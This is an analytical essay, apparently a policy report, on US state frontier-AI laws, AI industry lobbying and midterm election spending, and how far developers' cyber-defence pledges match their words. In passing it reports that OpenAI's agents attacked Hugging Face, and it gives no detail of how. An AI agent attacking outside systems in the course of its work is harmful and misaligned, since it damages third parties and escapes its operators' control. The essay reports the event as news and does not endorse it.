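An early dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as a high cyber risk. The group argued that OpenAI had promised in its framework to apply safeguards against misaligned behaviour to such a model, and had not done so. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods.

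The dispute was about what OpenAI's own words meant, because SB 53 lets developers set most of the standard themselves. The law punishes developers for breaking their own promises, so over time it might encourage vaguer ones, unless customers, journalists or officials object when a developer weakens its framework.

Binding companies to their promises can still improve on the voluntary system. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that only three of seven leading developers reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The Midas Project graded companies on the safety commitments they made at a summit in Seoul, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse, according to CSIS. Both groups favour stricter rules, but their findings suggest that many companies did less than they had promised. In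 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

SB 53 is less useful for accidents that fall short of catastrophe. It defines reportable incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face was far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. It is at best uncertain whether a developer would have to report such a break-in. OpenAI later proposed requiring developers to notify the victims, which would help fill that gap.

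### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The bill's first version was stricter. It required outside audits, protected whistleblowers, and covered cheap models distilled from larger ones, probably because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had succeeded with such a model that January.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the audits, the whistleblower protection and the clause on distilled models, and added California's $500 million revenue test. The act kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than SB 53's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell how well it works.

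OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act after Hochul signed it, while a political committee partly funded by a16z was campaigning against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. The two companies may have supported it because two similar state laws are easier to follow than two different ones, which partly addresses OpenAI's earlier complaint about a patchwork. A less flattering explanation is that the industry had already got the expensive parts removed. CSIS reports that the audit requirement faced fierce opposition and that the same few companies advise legislators in every jurisdiction, though so do many of the same researchers and campaigners.

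Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles SB 53 but makes outside audits compulsory. California and New York had dropped that requirement, and a16z had attacked it in 2024 as expensive and premature because auditors had no agreed standards. OpenAI says it supported SB 315, as well as independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. Audits were still optional in the version of the Massachusetts bill that CSIS compared, so OpenAI was apparently asking for more than that text required.

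OpenAI's acceptance of audits is better evidence of a real change than its praise for SB 53, because an auditor can find problems that a company would rather not publish, and the company has to pay for the audit. OpenAI had accepted audits by June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so that scandal does not explain its position. Pressure had been growing since April, though, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities.

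In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main duties from the Californian, New York and Illinois laws and then displace state rules on the same risks. It called this "reverse federalism". The duties that companies had already accepted could then become the most that any state could demand. On a sceptical reading, a company might support moderate state laws for that reason. But a federal law with compulsory audits would be much stricter than anything OpenAI supported in 2024 or 2025.

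### The endorsements of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more Californian bills. SB 813 would set up a process for the state to recognise independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. SB 1119 would make providers of companion chatbots protect children, and AB 1864 would make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, but did not say which.

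SB 813 addresses a weakness that opponents of SB 1047 had pointed out, which is that an audit is of little use if nobody knows who is qualified to do it. OpenAI still preferred that Congress require the assessments, so that all assessors would have to meet the same standards and protect sensitive information in the same way. But it now argued that California could lay the groundwork until Congress acted. In 2024 it had warned that state agencies would spread the available experts too thinly. SB 813 could have the same effect, but OpenAI evidently came to think the risk was worth taking.

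The timing of OpenAI's support allows two interpretations. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the support came too late to affect those votes, and backing bills that were likely to become law carried little risk. But Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign them, and he had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage. OpenAI could have asked for another veto or stayed silent. After that summer's incidents, though, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to new evidence or to political pressure.

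The content of the four bills OpenAI endorsed is more informative than the timing. As OpenAI describes them, SB 813 and AB 1405 would regulate the people who assess AI systems, but would not require frontier developers to submit models for assessment. AB 1864 is a resilience measure with legal force, placing duties on DNA suppliers. Only SB 1119 would place direct duties on companies like OpenAI, and those concern children, not catastrophic risks. OpenAI therefore conceded less by endorsing these bills than by supporting compulsory audits in Illinois. That support remains the strongest evidence from the states that its position had changed.

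## What the industry's lobbying and election money sought

The AI industry has also spent millions on lobbyists and election campaigns. The sums show which laws it cares about most, though seldom why.

### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

OpenAI was trying to narrow the EU's AI Act in 2022, before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, describes European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried the Act would treat general-purpose AI as "high-risk", a category with strict duties such as human oversight. In September OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall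 on companies that apply a model to a risky task rather than on those that build it.

The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI and other large companies much of what they wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. Because several companies wanted the same change, nobody can tell how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

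Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, thought the paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. TIME contrasted the paper with Sam Altman's public calls for regulation, but OpenAI wrote it eight months before he proposed licences to the US Senate, so the company may have changed its mind. The month he testified, however, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

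The European documents record what OpenAI asked for, which American lobbying disclosures do not. Organisations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter roughly how much they spent, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which bodies they contacted. They don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how much they spent on each subject. A company that spent $1 million trying to strengthen a bill could therefore file the same report as one that spent $1 million trying to defeat it.

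AI companies' lobbying spending has grown quickly. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

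These totals combine companies that want different things. Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than OpenAI has, and Nvidia has its own interest in where it may sell chips. The growth shows that Washington's decisions now matter more to all three, as expected with at least 99 AI bills before Congress, but they did not necessarily all lobby against regulation.

### The campaign to displace state laws

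The industry's political groups most consistently sought federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state laws that specifically regulate AI, as part of a budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, as Matt Perault confirmed in the firm's *Who Regulates AI?*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

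The moratorium would have suspended state rules for frontier developers without creating federal ones. It fits poorly with a16z's principle that states should police harmful uses of AI while Congress governs how developers build it. The House version would also have suspended many state rules on use, such as civil rules for employers that use AI to choose staff. a16z could reply that general laws against fraud and discrimination would have stayed in force.

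Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, a guest in the same discussion, compared state rules on AI models to letting California redesign the engine of every car. He thought a state should instead set speed limits and decide who may drive. But for decades federal law has let California set its own exhaust standards, which affect engines directly. Other states have adopted them, and carmakers have complained about the cost but kept selling cars.

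In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. His order put no new duties on developers. In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

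Later proposals offered more in return. The table compares what the states would lose with what developers would owe instead.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would owe instead |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| Trump's order (December 2025) | Any laws that courts strike down | Nothing new |
| a16z's roadmap (December 2025) | Laws on how developers build models | Basic "model facts" and protections for children |
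| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Laws on the same severe risks | Government tests, yearly audits, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Depends on the final text |
| Trahan's outline of the act (November 2026) | Only laws less protective than the federal one | At least the federal duties |

"One national rulebook" can mean almost no rules or fairly strict ones. OpenAI's version would replace state laws with federal duties that are stricter in some respects, whereas the moratorium would have had states give up their laws with no federal duties in return. A company that objects only to a patchwork of state laws might still dislike Trahan's outline, because states could keep adding to the federal duties.

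### Who paid for the election campaigns

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates. It planned to spend up to $125 million on congressional candidates of either party who favour a single national approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

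Published figures for what it raised range from $50 million to $140 million. The lowest comes from the main committee's 2025 filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which NOTUS reports as $50.3 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million, which made up almost all of that sum. The committee raised another $25 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That brings the total to about $75 million, in line with the $75.1 million that the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform lists.

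The network announced the $140 million figure, which includes affiliated groups. It seems to include promises too, since NDTV Profit describes it as money committed. At least one promise fell through when Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the network's campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes in this election cycle, mainly to help Republicans. Each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which together is less than half of their total. They may want many other things from politicians, such as looser rules for cryptocurrency, so the whole sum should not be counted as money spent against AI regulation.

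Public First, a rival network that started a few months after Leading the Future, backs candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's contributions on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), though Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself. Anthropic's restriction is weaker than it looks, because its money can pay for public education and free other donors' money for campaigns.

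Neither network is fully open about its money. In spring 2026, Public First had not disclosed who funded its super PACs, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which makes it hard to see who ultimately received it. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

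Meta concentrated on state politics, where most of the binding AI laws have come from. By February 2026 it had announced plans to put $20 million into a committee in California and $45 million into another called the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (Kimelman, 2026) reports that large AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $39 million in 2025 to influence California's lawmakers and policies.

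### What the election money achieved

The next table compares the two networks, using figures that NDTV Profit published after the election of 3 November.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
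| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted regulation spent at least as much on the elections as its main opponent. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about the elections when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million, but Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that AI super PACs had spent only $79 million on House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The tracker counts only the spending for or against federal candidates that committees report to the FEC. Leading the Future also put over $2 million into Florida's governor's race, and Public First transferred $3 million to a committee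 supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Such spending probably explains part of the gap. The $79 million is the better figure for federal races because anyone can check it against the filings.

More than a quarter of that money went into the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future got the result it wanted with about half of Public First's budget. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the primary doesn't show that voters reject regulation. Nobody knows whether Bores would have won without the advertisements against him.

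The campaign may still have frightened other legislators. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes such spending as partly a message. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may quietly drop a bill, and no filing would record it. But Bores told The Intercept that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

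Leading the Future's 85% success rate looks much better than Public First's 59%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how safe seats can inflate a success rate, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White also found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent most of their money in competitive races supporting candidates who lost.

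Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had also put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, so the other 95% did not all go to safe seats. The share for contested general elections may have risen at the end, because groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, much of it in the final weeks, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost her race. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election as a whole, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites.

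Money spent on a likely winner can still buy goodwill. Leading the Future backed Representative Jay Obernolte in California's June primary as one of its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. Donors linked to the AI industry also gave directly to leaders of both parties. White's publication, Citation Needed, lists $108,887 for Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,300 for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries.

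Candidates who benefit from Leading the Future's spending may still disagree with its donors about AI. Byron Donalds, the Republican it helped in Florida, supported state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Many of the group's advertisements discuss the economy or immigration and never mention AI, so its candidates have little reason to feel bound by its position on the issue.

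But opponents of regulation need fewer votes in Congress than supporters do. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to advance. If 50 senators supported a bill on frontier models and a campaign persuaded two of them to oppose it, the remaining supporters would need 12 more votes instead of 10. Leading the Future could therefore lose prominent races and still help prevent a law.

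### Whether anyone campaigned for resilience

If enforcement and resilience are to replace rules on developers, governments have to pay for police, testers and better-defended hospitals. Lobbying for that money can cost a company far less than paying for them directly. In a hypothetical example, a $10 million campaign that raised the chance of a $1 billion hospital cyber defence programme by five percentage points would add $50 million in expected public spending, five times its cost.

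OpenAI asked for such measures in its June blueprint, and a16z did so in its roadmap. OpenAI's endorsement of California's DNA screening bill is the clearest case of a large developer using its influence to support a particular resilience law, although the bill would impose duties on another industry.

The industry's election spending included no visible effort of a comparable kind. When Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements, it promised to support candidates who would advance a national framework for AI, create jobs and protect families. It also mentioned national security, which could include cyber defence, but it did not ask for money for hospitals, DNA screening, model testing or prosecutors. There appear to be no reports of the network backing a candidate for supporting such spending or attacking one for opposing it.

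Public First's record is nearly as limited. One of the Republicans it supported, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, had introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, which is a form of government testing. But there is no public evidence that Public First supported her for that reason, and it does not seem to have campaigned for hospital defences either.

Lobbying is harder to judge because news reports on it usually give only totals. The disclosures name bills, so a researcher could check which AI companies lobbied on the annual spending bills that fund CAISI, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. Lobbying on those bills would not prove that a company wanted the agencies better funded, since it might only hope to sell the government its own cyber tools. Reporters who follow AI money look mainly for fights over regulation, so they could have missed a quiet effort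 to fund hospitals. But they would probably have noticed a campaign for resilience anywhere near as large as the one for preemption.

### What the money can prove about motives

Spending shows how much donors want something, but not why they want it. Andreessen and Horowitz would spend the same amount whether they sincerely believe that fifty sets of rules would ruin startups or simply want their investments to face no rules at all.

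When a16z supported a moratorium on state AI laws without federal duties in return, it weakened its claim that it mainly wants Congress, instead of the states, to regulate how developers build models. Its support suggests that the patchwork of state laws was not its main objection. The firm was not being hypocritical, since it has always openly opposed most such duties.

The gifts from Brockman, OpenAI's president, are weaker evidence about the company, because he and his wife gave their own money. In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory tests and audits, while a network Brockman had helped to fund was campaigning for lighter rules. The two positions overlap on preemption but differ on how much the federal law should require. Brockman withheld the second gift after pressure from employees, so that decision doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

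The same standard applies to Anthropic. Its roughly $40 million for Public First Action shows that it wants stricter rules, but a company hoping to burden its competitors might fund the same campaign. The rules Anthropic supports would bind it too and spare most small firms, which is evidence against that explanation. But the explanation remains possible because the rules would also bind OpenAI and Google.

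Neither Anthropic nor a16z is known to have put serious political money into resilience. Anthropic argues for both rules on developers and public defences, and it has paid to promote the rules. The omission matters more for a16z, which offers enforcement and defence largely in place of such rules. Its founders' best-documented spending on AI policy went to a network that campaigned to displace state laws.

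## What companies spend on defence, and whether it matches what they say

AI companies also pay for defence directly, through grants and through free or cheaper use of their models. The sums have grown quickly. OpenAI started its cybersecurity grants with $1 million in 2023 and offered another $10 million in credits in February 2026, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. In September 2026 it pledged $1 billion. But developers mostly offer access to their own products, and much less cash that a hospital or water company could spend as it liked.

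| Programme | Pledged | Form | Recipients | Paid, or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants (2023, February 2026) | $1 million, then $10 million | Credits or cash, then credits | Security projects and companies | Socket, a security company, among the first to get 2026 credits |
| Google's support for cybersecurity clinics (2023, 2024) | Over $25 million | Mostly cash | Universities whose students help local organisations | New clinics opened |
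| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund (since October 2023) | Over $10 million | Cash | Independent researchers | Over $5 million to 11 grantees in one round |
| Meta's Purple Llama (since December 2023) | No sum given | Free software | Anyone | Security tests and filters for AI models |
| Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender (since 2024) | No sum given | Google's own work | Users of the repaired software | 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025 |
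| Anthropic's Project Glasswing (April 2026) | Up to $100 million, plus $4 million | Credits, plus cash | Large technology firms, maintainers of critical software | Thousands of serious flaws found, few fixed by the launch |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants (June 2026) | Over $130 million | Grants | Not named in June | Still being finalised in June |
| OpenAI's policy grants (August 2026) | $1 million, plus up to $1 million | Cash, plus credits | 14 independent projects | Due in 2027 |
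| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (September 2026) | $1 billion, for use within six months | Subsidised access, training, support | Utilities, local governments, small banks and others | Too early |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's support for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab (October 2026) | Up to £200 million | Credits, access, support | A new independent non-profit | Too early |

The AI Safety Fund, which several developers and philanthropists set up, has one of the clearer records of payment. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that have received more than $5 million in total. One project, at the California Institute of Technology, is developing a way to detect dangerous proteins that imitate known ones. The fund pays outsiders in cash, but its grants average less than half a million dollars per project, even though some of the world's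 richest companies back it.

Andreessen Horowitz contributes to defence as an investor. In 2023 it led a $20 million investment in Socket, which blocks malicious open-source software. Granted AI names Socket as an early recipient of OpenAI's credits. Such investments can make society safer, but they favour products for customers who can pay, rather than for a rural clinic with no security budget.

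### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has announced three sums that are easy to confuse.

The largest commitment is $25 billion, which the OpenAI Foundation pledged in October 2025 to curing diseases and AI resilience. It gave no deadline. In December it still had not said how quickly it would grant the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. It also didn't divide the total between the two causes, so outsiders can't tell how much resilience will get.

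In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by board chair Bret Taylor, divides this among four programmes: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and communities. Taylor said the sum included early money towards the $25 billion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

The smallest figure is the only one solely for resilience. In his June essay comparing AI with fire and electricity, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about 13% of the year's $1 billion and 0.5% of the $25 billion. It is also close to the $140 million that the super PAC network Leading the Future said it had raised, though from different donors.

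The grants cover biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Research on young people is worthwhile, but it does little to protect targets such as hospitals from ransomware.

Zaremba promised to publish the grants soon, but the OpenAI Foundation's home page describes the resilience programme in a single line and names no recipients. The Foundation has given more detail about its other work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), published in September, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described several of the projects. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million. There may be an innocent reason for the difference, such as unfinished contracts, and the tax return covering 2026 isn't due until 2027. Until the Foundation or its tax filings show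 who received what, the $130 million is better evidence that the Foundation intends to fund resilience than that anyone is better protected.

Critics compare these sums with the Foundation's wealth. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put its stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion in October 2025. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the Foundation's first $40.5 million in community grants "embarrassingly small", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. Whether or not that rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation, 5% of $130 billion would be $6.5 billion, more than six times what it planned to invest.

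The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation can't easily sell its shares in an unlisted company, and a new grant-maker that hurried to give away billions would waste a lot of the money. But the shares also create a conflict of interest, since a law that slowed OpenAI down would probably reduce their value and leave the Foundation with less to give away. A researcher who depends on its grants might hesitate to recommend such a law.

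### What a billion dollars of access is worth

OpenAI's largest pledge, made by the company itself, is $1 billion for subsidised access to its cyber models, with training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). OpenAI aims for defenders to use the full amount within six months, and gives priority to those with small security budgets, such as water companies, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks.

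This is a lot of money even for OpenAI. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion this year. A billion dollars in six months would be nearly 6% of its revenue for that period, and about 2% of the $45 billion in cash that it is on track to burn this year, largely on computing.

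OpenAI's pledge also looks substantial beside one estimate of need. In its budget proposal for 2025, the Biden administration asked for $800 million to help about 2,000 poorly funded American hospitals adopt basic security practices, or about $400,000 each. The pledge is larger, but it also has to cover water, power, banking and local government.

However, the hospitals could have spent the government's money on staff, backups and new equipment, while OpenAI's credits buy only the use of a model. If, to use invented numbers, running the model costs OpenAI 40 cents for every dollar it would normally charge, a gift of $1 million in credits costs the company $400,000. A hospital that most needs a technician can't use the credits to hire one, but the gift may be worth the full $1 million to a hospital whose technician has too much code to check.

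OpenAI evidently knows that access alone isn't enough, because it is also training defenders through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which helps thousands of American public bodies, including schools and public hospitals, deal with cyberattacks. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access to Daybreak and technical help. It reports that the states' and utilities' teams found and repaired flaws without interrupting the water supply, but not how many flaws they found or whether an outsider checked the repairs.

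Defenders may not be able to use that much access in six months. By September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had been approved to use Daybreak. If they shared the $1 billion equally, each would have to use $500,000 worth by March. A large bank could do that, but a town's water company might struggle to use a tenth of it. The total used will depend on how many small organisations join and how much help they get, so it will be a better measure of spending on defence than the amount pledged.

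Credits can also bring OpenAI customers, since a utility that rebuilds its security around the company's models may have to pay full price once the subsidy ends. The OpenAI Foundation has avoided this problem elsewhere. Its community grants let recipients choose any company's tools, or none. So does its $50 million programme for city services with the Rockefeller Foundation, according to Semana's *Rockefeller y OpenAI anuncian una alianza de US$50 millones* (2026). If OpenAI let water companies spend even part of the Daybreak money on a rival's product or a new employee, it would be easier to believe that the programme was mainly for their benefit.

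Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly offered up to $100 million in credits for its restricted model, Mythos Preview, but only $4 million in cash, which went to groups that maintain open-source software. The British government is putting £100 million into a biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Google DeepMind will contribute research help and access to its models (Engadget, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*). The credits may speed up vaccine design, but someone else will have to pay for laboratory work, trials and manufacturing.

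### Who gets the help, and for how long

Companies would do some of this work even if they had no concern for the public. Google runs a lot of open-source software, so when Big Sleep finds a flaw in it, Google protects itself as well as everyone else who uses it. OpenAI is building what it calls a Defense Factory to find flaws in its own systems and test repairs around the clock. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* shares the design so that others can copy it. Only sharing the design contributes to society, because OpenAI would have to protect its secrets anyway.

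Helping the large firms that first joined Glasswing, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, is reasonable even though they could have paid for their own access, because fixing flaws in widely used products also protects the people who use them. If Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, a nurse in a rural clinic gets the repair with the next update without having to know about it. This does little about a clinic's own mistakes, such as an old password that still opens the patient records. Somebody has to look at the clinic's network to deal with those.

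Google's clinics do this kind of work. Students, supervised by their teachers, examine the security of hospitals, schools and small towns for free. The programme is tiny compared with Daybreak, but its money pays for people, and trained students may go on to work for such organisations.

OpenAI's policy grants fund less defence work than their title suggests. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience. One project is plainly about defence. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to* reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, will design an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI. Another project, at Yonsei University in South Korea, will use AI to study how well the country's parliament supervises its government. The projects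 share $1 million in cash, or about $71,000 each, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). That is enough for useful research but not for protecting people at scale.

None of the large pledges is permanent. Daybreak's money is supposed to be gone by March 2027, and attackers will still be there in April. A developer can also end a programme whenever it likes, because no law obliges it to continue. (Governments do this too. The US government stopped funding MS-ISAC in 2025, so OpenAI's pilot supports an organisation that taxpayers used to pay for.)

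OpenAI made its billion-dollar pledge seven weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face and on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports it in that context. The timing invites suspicion, but the scandal explains at most the size of the pledge, because OpenAI had offered $10 million in credits five months before the attack. If OpenAI renews the pledge in 2027, after press coverage has faded, that will be better evidence of commitment than the original announcement.

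### The defenders window

OpenAI gives access rather than money because of the "defender's window", the time before attackers get equally good models. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the essay *The Defender's Window* (August 2026) that OpenAI began earlier that year to release its cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusts. Other companies have since published open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

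The plan depends on keeping attackers away from the best models while defenders get ready. Daybreak does this with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue lets verified defenders use OpenAI's ordinary models for common security work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more dangerous tasks. Anthropic went further with Glasswing, letting selected companies use Mythos Preview without releasing it to the general market.

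Both programmes therefore combine resilience with restriction, limiting access upstream to strengthen defence downstream. No law required these limits, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that society can rely on punishment and resilience and leave the models alone. Two of the companies that know the most about these models decided that defenders needed a head start and that only limiting access could provide it.

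How much the head start helps defenders depends on how early they get access to a new model and how quickly they can repair the flaws it finds. For example, a utility might have 900 flaws that the model could find, staff who can repair 100 a month, and six months before open-weight models catch up. Attackers could then use the 300 flaws that remain. If AI agents help the staff repair 150 a month, they finish just in time. But if they cannot start until OpenAI approves the utility's application two months later, 300 flaws remain even at the faster rate.

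Repairs already lag behind discovery. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of them had not yet been patched. Anthropic kept the details secret for that reason. Finding more flaws than people can fix could even help attackers if the list leaked.

Brockman describes a quicker repair, in which he asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 weaknesses, such as settings that let other people forge emails from him, and it had fixed them within an hour or so. This is impressive, but he owns the site, and nobody would have suffered if the model had broken it. A hospital that let an agent change its live systems in an afternoon would be taking a much greater risk. The model was also available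 to criminals, so he had no head start in finding simple flaws like these, and an attacker could have exploited them before he fixed them.

Fortune (2026) reports that in July Brockman hoped for a world in which defenders could use ten times as much computing power as attackers. That would be expensive if every defender had to do it alone. If a gang spends $10,000 on computing to break into one of 5,000 hospitals, and the hospitals don't know which one it will choose, each would have to spend $100,000 to outspend it tenfold, or $500 million in total. Sharing the work would be far cheaper. If the hospitals all use the same software for patient records, one thorough check and one repair protect them all. Brockman asks companies to share findings and repairs in this way. He also runs a company that sells computing power by the token, so he would profit if defenders bought more of it, and OpenAI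 has used his phrase as the title of a keynote on its business website. This commercial interest doesn't make his advice wrong, and he says that competitors' tools would also work.

Restricting access has drawbacks that the companies say little about. For now, the developer decides by its own rules who counts as a defender. Independent researchers and small foreign hospitals may find it harder to qualify than a famous bank. OpenAI started with the United States and planned to include partner countries later, but attackers can pick targets anywhere. Criminals might also steal an approved user's login, as they have already stolen keys to other commercial models. A law could at least set fair conditions for access and let people who are turned away appeal.

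The window also depends on companies that haven't promised to preserve it. Like Toner's adaptation buffer, it can end for everyone when a single developer publishes an equally good model, and OpenAI warns that attackers are already abusing open-weight models. A rule that binds all developers would protect the window better than voluntary restraint by two of them.

Greg Brockman admits that OpenAI underestimated its own models' real-world hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, the company had in July disbanded the team that assessed this risk. It may have moved the work elsewhere. Still, a developer that misjudges its models can't reliably judge when a window should open, however much it spends on other people's defences.

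### Who should pay for public protection

"No company can do this alone," Brockman writes, and he has a point. No developer could replace the ageing equipment of every hospital and water company in the world. Each company also has a reason to wait for another to pay for repairs to widely used software, because the repairs benefit its rivals and their customers too. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, and governments usually fund public goods through taxes because voluntary contributions fall short.

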